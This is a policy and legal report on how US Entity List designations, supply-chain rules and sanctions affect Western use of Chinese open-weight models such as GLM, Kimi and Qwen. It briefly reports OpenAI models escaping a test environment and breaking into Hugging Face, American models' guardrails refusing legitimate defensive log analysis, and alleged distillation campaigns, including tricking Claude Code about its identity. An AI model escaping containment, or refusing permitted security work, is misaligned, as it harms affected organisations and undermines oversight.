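# Entity Lists and the Use of Chinese Open-Weight AI Models in Western Government and Industry

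## Open-weight models, their Chinese developers and the ways to use them

The developer of an open-weight AI model publishes its weights, the numerical parameters learned in training, for anyone to download. Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models, and firms in the United States and other Western countries use them widely because they are cheap, capable and easy to adapt. But the US government treats several of the developers as security risks. In January 2025 it put one of them, Zhipu, on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to which exports of controlled items need a licence. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that more designations would be "on the table" (Uren, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, 2026).

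Most of the legal and technical difficulties in this field arise because blacklists name companies, but a published model is a file that anyone can copy, alter and pass on under another name.

### From weights to products

A language model is a calculation that predicts what comes next in a piece of text. Its weights are the billions or trillions of numbers in that calculation, which training adjusts until the predictions are good. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help.

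Open-weight models are less open than the common label "open source" suggests. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the commission that advises Congress on economic and security relations with China, distinguishes fully open-source models, which come with their code and training data, from open-weight models, which come with only their parameters. Most models that people call open are open-weight, so users can run and change them but cannot inspect their training data.

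People usually change a model by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a smaller, chosen set of examples to adjust the weights slightly. Both the original developers and outsiders do this. Moonshot's current flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is its earlier Kimi K3 with a great deal of further training. People also merge the weights of two models, or compress a model by storing each weight less precisely. A model changed in any of these ways is called a derivative model. By March 2026, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, had more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone.

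Suppose Alibaba publishes a Qwen model. A small firm in Ohio downloads it, fine-tunes it on a few thousand insurance contracts, compresses it to fit on one server and uploads the result as "ContractReader". A software vendor builds a claims-checking tool around ContractReader and sells subscriptions to insurers. The insurers' staff see the vendor's brand, but the tool's model still relies mostly on Alibaba's weights. The firm, the vendor and the insurers can do all this without contacting Alibaba.

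Distillation is another way to pass on abilities. A developer trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. This doesn't require the teacher's weights, so it also works on closed models that the public can reach only through an app or a programming interface (API). US officials accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5, a closed model from the American company Anthropic. Moonshot denies this, and Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* calls the allegation technically weak because Fable 5 appeared too late to have contributed much to Kimi K3's training.

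Distillation can also give a model more than one origin. In January 2025, DeepSeek released its R1 model along with smaller models into which it had distilled R1's reasoning. It built these on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and on Llama 3, from the American company Meta. The Llama versions therefore began with American weights and learned their style of reasoning from a Chinese model.

### Three ways to use a Chinese model

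The simplest way to use a Chinese open-weight model is through the developer's own app or API. Everything a user types goes to computers that the developer runs or rents, so the developer can read and store it. The developer also decides when the model changes. DeepSeek released a new version of V4.1-Flash on 17 October 2026, five weeks after the original (TechNode, *DeepSeek releases V4.1 Flash-1017 with stronger coding and agent capabilities*, 2026). The developer can also turn away customers. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand had overwhelmed its computers (Scientific American, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). A company can refuse customers for political reasons just as easily as for commercial ones like Moonshot's.

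Once the weights are public, other companies can offer the same model from their own machines. On the day Moonshot released K3's weights, the American marketplace OpenRouter, which passes requests on to competing hosts, already listed seven providers for it. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $15 per million of output (Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). With a Western cloud provider, the prompts go to that provider and need not reach China. The provider chooses which version to run, when to replace it and when to withdraw it. It is also subject to its own government's orders, so a single order to a large American cloud could end access for all of its customers. On a marketplace, a careful buyer has to check which host will handle the request, because the model's name doesn't show where the prompt will go.

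The third way is self-hosting, in which an organisation downloads the weights and runs them on its own or rented computers. Hugging Face did this in July 2026, after OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into its systems. Its staff wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruders. The safety guardrails on leading American models blocked the work, because the log was full of real attack commands and the models could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. So the company ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and, Uren reports, could guarantee that none of its sensitive data went elsewhere. A self-hoster keeps control of its prompts, updates the model only when it wants to, and holds a copy that no developer can switch off, although the owner of any rented computers can still shut them down.

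Self-hosting a large model requires expensive hardware. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters and takes up 1.51 terabytes, or about 16 bits per parameter. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but takes up only 1.56 terabytes, or between four and five bits per parameter, so Moonshot already ships it in a compact form. Both models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a fraction of the parameters process each token. This reduces computation, but the machine must normally keep all the weights in memory, which for models of this size requires a cluster of expensive chips. Smaller models need much less. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash, described in *阿里发布Qwen3.8-Flash，开源下一代Qwen4模型架构雏形* (凤凰网科技, 2026), has 125 billion parameters and would take up roughly 63 gigabytes at four bits per parameter. Many organisations that want a flagship model will therefore rent it from a cloud provider, and those that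 self-host will often choose a small model or a derivative of one.

Using a Western host or self-hosting changes where the data goes and who controls the service, but any flaw or hidden behaviour that training left in the weights remains.

### The developers and their models

Six companies matter most in the rest of this report. DeepSeek became famous abroad with its R1 model. Alibaba is a large e-commerce and cloud group. Zhipu, a spin-off of Tsinghua University, calls itself Z.ai outside China. Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun are younger start-ups.

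| Developer | Family | Leading recent model | Licence | Standing against the best US models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | V4.1-Flash-1017 (October 2026) | MIT for V4.1-Flash | Close behind, at a much lower price |
| Alibaba | Qwen | Qwen3.8-Max (August 2026) | Open release announced at launch, without terms | Second only to Claude Fable 5 in July, by Alibaba's account |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | GLM | GLM-5.4 (November 2026), weights promised; GLM-5.3 (August 2026), weights public | Zhipu's own for GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.3 about level in August |
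| Moonshot | Kimi | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Moonshot's own for the parent model, K3 | Behind only Claude Opus 5.5 in late October |
| MiniMax | MiniMax M | M2.5 (early 2026) | Modified MIT | A step behind in early 2026 |
| StepFun | Step | Step-3.5-Flash (early 2026) | Apache 2.0 | A step behind in early 2026 |

A table like this goes out of date within weeks. MiniMax and StepFun may well have stronger models by now. Zhipu's management expects to launch GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in December 2026 (吕, *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出*, 2026).

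Two releases in the summer of 2026 did most to bring Chinese models to Washington's attention. Zhipu gave GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding service on 13 June and published the weights on 16 June under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including commercial use (Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). It ranked third among all models on the Intelligence Index, the firm Artificial Analysis's composite of tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and agent work. Shen (2026), in *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model*, called it the first Chinese model to reach the global top three on a major benchmark. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. K3 was then the largest open-weight model, according to Feng (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*,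 and it entered the same index in fourth place with a score of 57.1.

Scores on that index can be compared only with others from the same date. K3.1 Pro, the stronger successor to K3, scored only 55 in October, apparently because Artificial Analysis had rescaled the index. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 on the later scale and three other leading American models, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, at 53. He thought this was the first time a model with open weights, or with weights about to be open, had come so close to the frontier. American companies have since released newer models. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute found a larger gap, with leading open-weight models four to seven months behind, depending on the measure, but the Chinese models it examined dated from April, before GLM-5.2 and K3. A lag of some months is a reasonable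 working estimate for late 2026, with little or none on some tests.

DeepSeek competes more on price. Early outside tests of V4.1-Flash suggested good value for money rather than a clear lead in ability (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*). The October update brought the model closer to the frontier, according to The Information's *DeepSeek's Upgraded V4.1-Flash Model Shakes Up AI Industry*. Alibaba's claim that Qwen3.8 is the world's No. 2 AI model is harder to assess because the company published no benchmarks when it made the claim in July (Constantin, 2026, *Alibaba says Qwen3.8 is the world's No.2 AI model*). At the formal launch in August, Alibaba expected to release the weights of the largest version, Qwen3.8-Max, the following week (祝, 2026, *阿里正式发布Qwen3.8 其中最大尺寸模型Qwen3.8-Max预计下周开源*).

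Chinese developers often sell access to a model before they publish its weights. The weights followed after three days for GLM-5.2, eleven for K3 and about two weeks for K3.1 Pro, whose weights were on Hugging Face by 5 November (TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026)). Zhipu released GLM-5.4 to subscribers on 23 November but has given no date for publishing the weights. It plans to open the API after a safety assessment and to release the weights "responsibly", as 罗 reported in *智谱发布GLM-5.4，瞄准泛AI编程领域* (2026). Until the weights are published, anyone who wants the newest model has to send prompts to a service the developer controls.

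Some licences have tightened too, mainly for companies that host models for others. Moonshot's 2025 licence for Kimi K2 required only that very large commercial users display the model's name. Under the K3 licence, a business that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates have combined revenue above $20 million over any twelve months. Every major Western cloud provider is well above that threshold. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence but GLM-5.3 under its own terms, which require an organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion to undergo a security review before offering the model as a service to others (IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026)). DeepSeek kept the MIT licence for V4.1-Flash. These differences matter for any rule about dealing with a named company, because a large host of K3 needs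 a contract with Moonshot, while downloading a file under the MIT licence requires no dealings with the developer beyond accepting its terms.

### Why the developers' nationality worries governments

The developers are subject to Chinese law and to pressure from the Chinese state, which might order them to hand over what foreign users have typed or to alter a model before its release. US officials also accuse some developers of helping the Chinese military or of copying American models through distillation.

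The legal side of the first worry rests largely on China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts" in accordance with law, and to keep secret what they learn about that work. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies request that help. The extent of the duty is disputed. Lawyers for the telecoms manufacturer Huawei argued to US regulators in 2018 that Chinese law does not empower the state to make a company plant backdoors in its equipment, and Article 8 requires the agencies to respect the lawful rights of individuals and organisations. Critics answer that Article 7 sets no clear limit on the help a company may have to give, that a Chinese company could hardly resist the security services in court, and that the duty of secrecy would hide any request from its customers.

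How much the law matters in practice depends on how someone uses the model. Users of DeepSeek's or Moonshot's own service send their prompts to a company that Chinese agencies can approach. A bank that runs K3 in its own data centre gives Moonshot no prompts to hand over. The remaining risk is that someone tampered with the weights, or with the software that came with them, before the bank downloaded them.

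## What an Entity List designation forbids

An Entity List designation restricts what others may send to a company but not what they may receive from it, so an American firm can lawfully download and run a model made by a listed developer. The listing matters when the firm sends something to the developer, such as hardware, unpublished code or, in some cases, the text of a prompt.

### How a company gets onto the list

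The Entity List is part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. BIS first published the list in February 1997 to warn exporters about foreign buyers who might divert goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The grounds for listing have since widened to include any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, according to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, revised November 2025).

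The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the list. The Commerce Department chairs it, the departments of State, Defense and Energy have seats, and the Treasury joins where appropriate. Any member agency can propose a name. According to the notice that listed Zhipu, in the Federal Register (2025), adding a company takes a majority vote and removing one takes a unanimous vote. Three votes are therefore enough to list a company, whether or not the Treasury takes part, and any single agency can then block its removal.

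The committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a company has been, is, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to US interests. This standard is far lower than proof, and the company need not have broken any export rule. The company gets no chance to object beforehand, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows BIS to add names in a final rule without notice or public comment. It can petition for removal afterwards. The committee then has 30 days to review the petition, and the restrictions stay in force during the review.

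BIS can consider diplomacy as well as evidence when it decides who is on the Entity List. In the same notice that listed Zhipu, BIS removed three Indian nuclear organisations, partly to make energy cooperation with India easier.

Each entry on the list sets out which items need a licence and how BIS will treat applications. For Zhipu, exporters need a licence for every item subject to the EAR, and BIS applies a "presumption of denial", which means it will refuse an application unless the applicant persuades it otherwise. The EAR's licence exceptions, which let exporters send some items without applying, are generally unavailable when a listed company is a party to the deal.

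### What counts as "subject to the EAR"

BIS's authority extends only to items "subject to the EAR." BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* includes in this category everything located in the United States, everything of US origin anywhere in the world, foreign goods that contain more than a set share of controlled US parts or software (usually 25 percent by value for shipments to China), and certain foreign products made with specified US technology. The category covers ordinary goods such as office chairs as well as advanced or military items, so Zhipu cannot buy even an office chair that is subject to the EAR without a licence, though almost anyone else abroad can.

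Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified software or technology stops being subject to the EAR once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example by posting it on an open website. The exceptions are certain encryption software and computer files for making guns. The EAR also exclude the results of fundamental research and any information that isn't "technology", which the regulations define roughly as the know-how needed to develop, make or use a product.

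Open weights fit this exclusion well. Lawyers could argue about whether weights are software or technology, but it makes no difference once the weights are public. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added a category to the EAR for the weights of certain AI models. BIS never enforced that rule, and it deleted the category on 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) records.

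Zhipu's MIT licence on GLM-5.2 lets anyone pass the model on, but the terms of the newer GLM-5.3 include a security review for very large hosts. This appears to limit use rather than dissemination, in which case GLM-5.3 still counts as published, but the regulation doesn't settle the point.

BIS states that it has no jurisdiction over imports and that listing a company does not prohibit buying from it. BIS still treats any transaction with a listed company as a "red flag" that calls for extra checks. To forbid purchases, the government would have to use other powers, such as sanctions.

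### A worked example: an American firm and GLM

Suppose an American software firm wants to build a product on GLM-5.2. In the table, "free" means the Entity List doesn't restrict the activity, and "licensable" means the firm needs a licence that BIS would presumably refuse.

| What the firm does | Status | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads the weights | Free | BIS does not regulate imports, and the weights are published |
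| Runs them on its own machines | Free | Nothing goes to Zhipu |
| Fine-tunes them in-house | Free | Nothing goes to Zhipu |
| Posts the derivative for anyone to download | Free | Open internet posting counts as publication under eCFR § 734.7 |
| Releases the derivative only to approved users | Unclear | It may not count as published |
| Pays for Zhipu's hosted service | Free, with a red flag | BIS does not bar purchases or, in themselves, bank transfers |
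| Puts ordinary text in prompts to that service | Free | Most such text isn't "technology" under BIS § 734.3 |
| Puts unpublished source code or technical data in prompts | Licensable | It sends an item subject to the EAR to a listed company |
| Reports a bug in public | Free | The report is published |
| Describes a bug privately | Unclear | It depends on the technical detail |
| Sends a code fix privately | Licensable | Unpublished software is subject to the EAR |
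| Shares unpublished technology | Licensable | All items subject to the EAR need a licence |
| Rents computing power to Zhipu | Unclear, and licensable for large overseas data centres | BIS changed its rules in November 2026 |

The firm's fine-tuned model is in the United States, so it is subject to the EAR until the firm publishes it. This has no consequences while the model stays on the firm's servers. The firm needs a licence to email the file to Zhipu, but not to post it on Hugging Face, even though Zhipu's engineers can download it there like everyone else. The result is odd, but it follows from a system that controls private transfers and exempts public knowledge.

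Using Zhipu's hosted service carries legal risk beyond the payment itself, because the customer also sends Zhipu data. A request to summarise a news article raises no export question, but Zhipu sells GLM through a coding service that reads the customer's code. Unpublished source code written in America is subject to the EAR, so sending it to a listed company's servers is an export that needs a licence. BIS's FAQs don't discuss prompts, so this reading rests on the text of the regulations alone. A customer can avoid the problem by running the weights itself or by using an American host that passes nothing to Zhipu.

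A customer faces a further risk if it knows that the developer's service runs on smuggled chips. BIS treats it as a violation to finance or service an item known to have been exported illegally. It is an open question whether buying answers generated on such a chip counts as financing or servicing it.

A firm cannot rely on the licence exception for software updates and bug fixes, in eCFR's *§ 740.13 Technology and software—unrestricted (TSU)*, to send Zhipu a private code fix. A listed company can benefit from an exception only if its entry on the list provides for one, and Zhipu's entries require a licence for all items and name no exceptions. The firm's engineers can instead contribute the fix through a public code repository.

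Sharing technology includes sharing it inside the United States. If the firm shows unpublished source code to a foreign Zhipu employee visiting its California office, BIS may treat this as a "deemed export", as though the code had left the country. The rule is different for physical goods, and the firm may sell that visitor a computer unless it knows the visitor plans to take it abroad without a licence. Joint research is also possible if the partners are free to publish the results, but any unpublished data or code that goes into the project may still need a licence.

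Renting out computing power used to be the largest gap. BIS concluded in a January 2009 opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR. The law firm Wiley describes this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The export rules stopped a cloud company from shipping chips to Zhipu but not from letting Zhipu use them remotely.

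*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a BIS rule that took effect on 19 November, narrowed the gap. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre if they know it will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. That is equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres that already supply more than this have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

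The new rule applies to companies based on where they are headquartered, so it covers Moonshot and DeepSeek as well as Zhipu. Exports and transfers of chips abroad trigger it. An American firm that rents a few servers in Virginia to Zhipu, using chips it bought in the United States, therefore still seems to fall under the older opinions, though the arrangement raises a red flag. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of past remote access "contestable", so what is allowed may well change.

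### Subsidiaries and parent companies

A listing applies to the companies it names and to their branches, which are legally part of them. It doesn't automatically apply to their subsidiaries, sister companies or parents, so in January 2025 BIS individually listed ten Zhipu companies in Beijing, Hangzhou, Nanjing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. If a customer contracts with an unlisted affiliate in another country, the licence requirement applies only if that affiliate is acting as a front or agent for a listed company, or if the goods will be passed on to one.

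BIS tried to close this gap with its Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025. The rule extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 percent owned by listed parties, "directly or indirectly, individually or in aggregate" (Skadden, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, 2025). A Singapore firm owned 30 percent by one listed company and 25 percent by another would have fallen under the rule. If an exporter knew that a listed company held a share but couldn't find out its size, that uncertainty was a red flag (International Trade Insights, 2025).

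The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks before the Trump administration suspended it for one year from 10 November 2025, as part of a trade deal with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. As of early December 2026 the rule is still suspended, but it will return within weeks unless BIS acts again. China extended the suspension of its own export controls on 16 American organisations for the same two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Both governments appear to be using these measures as leverage in negotiations, which makes it hard for compliance departments to plan for them.

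If the rule returns, listing a company will also cover the businesses it owns, but listing a subsidiary will not cover its parent or the rest of the group.

### Which developers are on the list

According to official notices and press reports up to late November 2026, Zhipu is the only one of the six main developers on the Entity List under its own name. BIS explained the listing in one sentence that covered all ten companies, saying that they "advance the People's Republic of China's military modernization" by developing and integrating advanced AI research.

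The committee approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List in 2025, along with the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies, but the administration held the listings back to avoid friction with Beijing. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, relayed this from a June 2026 Reuters report. A year earlier, a senior State Department official had told Reuters that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence operations. The approval has no legal effect until BIS publishes it, so exporters may deal with DeepSeek as they would with any other unlisted Chinese company.

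The pressure on Moonshot began in July 2026, a few days after it unveiled Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused the company of obtaining servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips, using more of these chips in Thailand, and distilling Anthropic's Fable model. *White House* (Stan, 2026), which covers the accusation, also reports that Nvidia's chief executive favoured embracing Chinese AI over banning it. Treasury Secretary Bessent said the same month that more designations were "on the table", which made Moonshot an obvious candidate, but BIS did not include the company in its next round of relevant listings, in November.

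That round concerned chips. On 23 November BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and six other firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Revell (2026) reported the rule the same day in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026).

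Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS named no parent company for Apex and cited a "significant risk" of chip diversion without finding that any had occurred. Alibaba replied that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would use all legal avenues to protect its rights. The listing doesn't extend to Alibaba itself or change anything for people who use Qwen models.

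MiniMax and StepFun have attracted less attention. The US government has accused both of distillation, but neither was among the companies BIS listed in January 2025 or November 2026.

Someone deciding whether to install a model can't tell from the grounds for these listings whether it leaks data, contains a backdoor or writes insecure code. BIS listed Zhipu because of what its research does for the Chinese military, and Megaspeed and Apex because of where chips might end up. A user might reasonably infer that a company close to the Chinese military is more likely to tamper with a model if asked, but that is an inference about motive, and the committee did not have to examine any model to reach its decision.

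### The distillation charge

The fullest version of the distillation accusation is NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory published in September that names all six developers. The three US security agencies allege that since at least late 2024 these companies have used millions of requests to extract billions of tokens from American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew about it.

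American AI companies don't offer their services in China, so the developers allegedly bought access through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. According to the advisory, teams shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk, and software switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. The developers especially wanted the models' written reasoning, which is valuable training material because it shows the steps to an answer as well as the answer. The agencies also accuse MiniMax of trying to trick Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

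The agencies say Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and data from GPT-4o to train the earlier Kimi K2. Moonshot denies distilling Fable 5, and the timing gives its denial some support. Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use on 9 June 2026, according to its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Moonshot unveiled K3 five weeks later. That was too little time for Fable 5 to have shaped the main training of so large a model, but enough to collect examples for the final stage of fine-tuning.

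The advisory's dates for DeepSeek are a bigger problem. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025. R1 had come out in January 2025. DeepSeek released updated versions of both models during 2025, which may account for some of the entries, but nobody could have distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025, so either the dates or the list must be partly wrong. The models that Moonshot allegedly distilled also include GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published under a permissive licence, so using its outputs required no deception.

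Whether distillation was the "core" of these companies' work depends on the stage of training. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens in V3's main training run, according to its technical report. Ten billion distilled tokens would be less than a tenth of one percent of that. Later stages need far less data, though. DeepSeek used only about 800,000 examples to pass R1's reasoning on to its smaller models. A few billion well-chosen tokens could therefore greatly improve a model's coding or reasoning, but they couldn't replace the rest of the work of building it. Given the detail about methods, the agencies are probably right that large-scale distillation took place, but their claim that it was the critical core of development is much weaker.

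BIS could still list a company for distillation, because the activity only has to be contrary to US interests and need not involve an item subject to the EAR. But a listing would do little to stop distillation. BIS has long held that letting a foreigner use software on an American server is not an export if they cannot download it, so selling a listed company access to a chatbot would not normally need a licence. American AI companies keep Chinese developers out through their own terms of use and by blocking accounts. The three immediate steps that NSA, CISA and FBI recommend are also for the companies whose models are being copied, not for people who use the Chinese models. They are to detect suspicious traffic, subtly alter the answers that suspected distillers receive, and share intelligence.

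### Zhipu since January 2025

Zhipu has been on the list for almost two years. On paper, the listing cut it off from every American product, down to routine software and spare parts, except for shipments already on their way, which had until 18 February 2025 to arrive. Exporters already needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, so the listing changed less there. It extended the licence requirement to all the more ordinary products and added a presumption that BIS would refuse.

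The listing did not keep Zhipu from competing. Seventeen months later, the company published GLM-5.2, then among the best models in the world, and it has since released two stronger ones. Nobody can tell how much better these models would have been if Zhipu had had free access to American goods. The September advisory alleges that by mid-2026 Zhipu had distilled billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If that is right, the listing did not cut Zhipu off from American AI either.

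The listing took no legal rights away from users of the downloaded models. Hugging Face, an American company, ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware to investigate a break-in it suffered in July 2026. Zhipu, the model's developer, had by then been on the list for eighteen months, but Hugging Face needed no licence because it sent Zhipu nothing. The listing is a greater burden on firms that want to deal with Zhipu directly, for support, joint engineering or its hosted coding service.

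Large cloud providers may find such a relationship harder to avoid. They could host GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence without contacting Zhipu, but the largest of them must undergo the security review to host GLM-5.3. If the review requires them to give Zhipu unpublished technical details of their systems, they will need a licence from BIS.

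## Legal powers that could restrict private use in the United States

The federal government has powers that could stop an American company from running a Chinese model even if the company never deals with the developer. As of early December 2026, it had not used any of them against an open-weight model. The Commerce Department's authority over foreign technology in US supply chains is the broadest, because it covers the use of a product. Treasury sanctions mainly cut off dealings with the developer, and an import exclusion order probably can't stop a download.

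### Commerce's supply-chain rules

In May 2019 President Trump signed Executive Order 13873, which declared a national emergency over foreign adversaries' ability to exploit American information technology. The order covers any "acquisition, importation, transfer, installation, dealing in, or use" of information technology whose supplier is owned by, controlled by, or under the jurisdiction of a foreign adversary. The Commerce Department classes China as a foreign adversary, so all six main developers meet this condition.

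Commerce must also conclude that the transaction poses an undue risk of sabotage or of catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure or the digital economy, or is otherwise an unacceptable risk to national security. It can then block a single transaction, allow it on conditions, or write a rule for a whole class of products. In January 2025 it wrote such a rule for connected vehicles, barring certain Chinese and Russian software starting with model year 2027. That rule exempts most open-source software whose complete source code is public. The same exemption in an AI rule might not help users of Qwen or Kimi, because their developers publish the weights without the training data.

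The closest precedent is Commerce's ban on the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky in June 2024, its first under these powers. Commerce reasoned that Russia could compel the company to hand over customers' data, send them malicious updates or withhold updates they needed. It also worried that buyers wouldn't know when products sold under other firms' names contained Kaspersky's code. Kaspersky had to stop new sales to Americans in July 2024 and updates at the end of September, when reselling its software or building it into other products also became illegal. People who kept using the software faced no penalty.

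Commerce could leave existing Kaspersky users alone because antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates. Kimi K3 needs no updates, so if Commerce only forbade Moonshot to supply Americans, every copy already downloaded would keep working. To end private use, Commerce would have to prohibit hosting or running the model. The order appears to permit this because it includes the word "use", but Commerce did not attempt such a ban with Kaspersky.

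The procedure also takes time because Commerce normally notifies the parties to a transaction and considers their response before making a final decision. For the car rule, it published a proposal and took comments. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the legal basis for the order and for most US sanctions, sets a further limit.

### Emergency powers and sanctions

To use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. The president can then prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) usually does this by "blocking" a named company, which freezes its American assets and forbids Americans to deal with it.

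Blocking Moonshot would quickly remove K3 from large American clouds, because the cloud companies could no longer sign or pay for the agreement with Moonshot that K3's licence requires. Customers couldn't buy Moonshot's own service either.

It is less clear what would happen to a copy that an American firm already runs on its own servers. The firm would violate the sanctions only if Moonshot still had an interest in that copy. Moonshot's licence terms for K3 suggest that it does. But in November 2024, in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not sanction certain programs used by Tornado Cash, a service for disguising cryptocurrency payments. The court held that the programs were not property because nobody could alter them or exclude anyone from using them. Similarly, Moonshot can't recall weights it has published, but it does claim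 rights over them. Whether US copyright protects model weights is unsettled.

IEEPA also contains an exemption, the Berman Amendment, that stops the president from restricting imports or exports of "information or informational materials". Congress widened it in 1994 to cover new media such as CD-ROMs, "regardless of format or medium of transmission", as the federal court in *Tiktok Inc. v. Trump* recounted. That court blocked Commerce's 2020 restrictions on TikTok, largely because they would have stopped Americans from exchanging such materials. Executive Order 13873 is based on IEEPA, so the exemption limits Commerce's supply-chain rules too.

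It is unclear whether model weights count as informational materials. They may qualify because the Treasury's main condition is that the material already exists, and weights are a finished, published file. But the government could argue that the exemption protects things people read, watch or listen to, whereas a model is a working tool. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that a company suing over export controls on Anthropic's models raised a version of this argument in June 2026. In *Governments Reply In Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025), filed in a lawsuit over sanctions, U.S. government lawyers themselves used the exemption to argue that a ban on providing "services" was narrower than the plaintiffs feared.

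The *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (U.S. Congress, 2023) requires the president to impose at least five of twelve listed sanctions on a foreign company that knowingly took part in, or benefited from, significant theft of American trade secrets, if the theft threatens national security, foreign policy or the economy. The sanctions include blocking, an Entity List designation and bans on bank transfers. The president can waive them in the national interest, and the act expires in January 2030. The act exempts imported goods but defines goods to exclude "technical data", so a downloader probably couldn't rely on that exception. However, the blocking power operates through IEEPA, so a downloader has a good argument that the informational-materials exemption still applies.

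This act fits Treasury Secretary Bessent's July 2026 threat against foreign developers: "we have the ability to sanction them because of this theft", according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). It would be hard to show that distillation is theft of a trade secret. A company can't easily claim that answers it sells to the public are secret, though it has a better case that the reasoning it hides from customers is.

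The government first used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act in February 2026, against a Russian national and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). On 19 October it sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury had convicted of stealing the company's AI secrets. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) identifies them as Ding's start-up, a Beijing venture firm that funded it, and three related partnerships. OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) bans all transactions with the partnerships except the import of goods. None of the six main model developers was on the list.

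### An import exclusion order

The International Trade Commission, a federal agency, can block imports that infringe American patents, copyrights or trademarks, or that depend on stolen trade secrets. A private company such as Anthropic could start a case by filing a complaint, and nobody would have to find a threat to national security. If the commission found a violation, it could tell customs officers to block the goods and order sellers already in the country to stop selling them. The president would have 60 days to overrule it.

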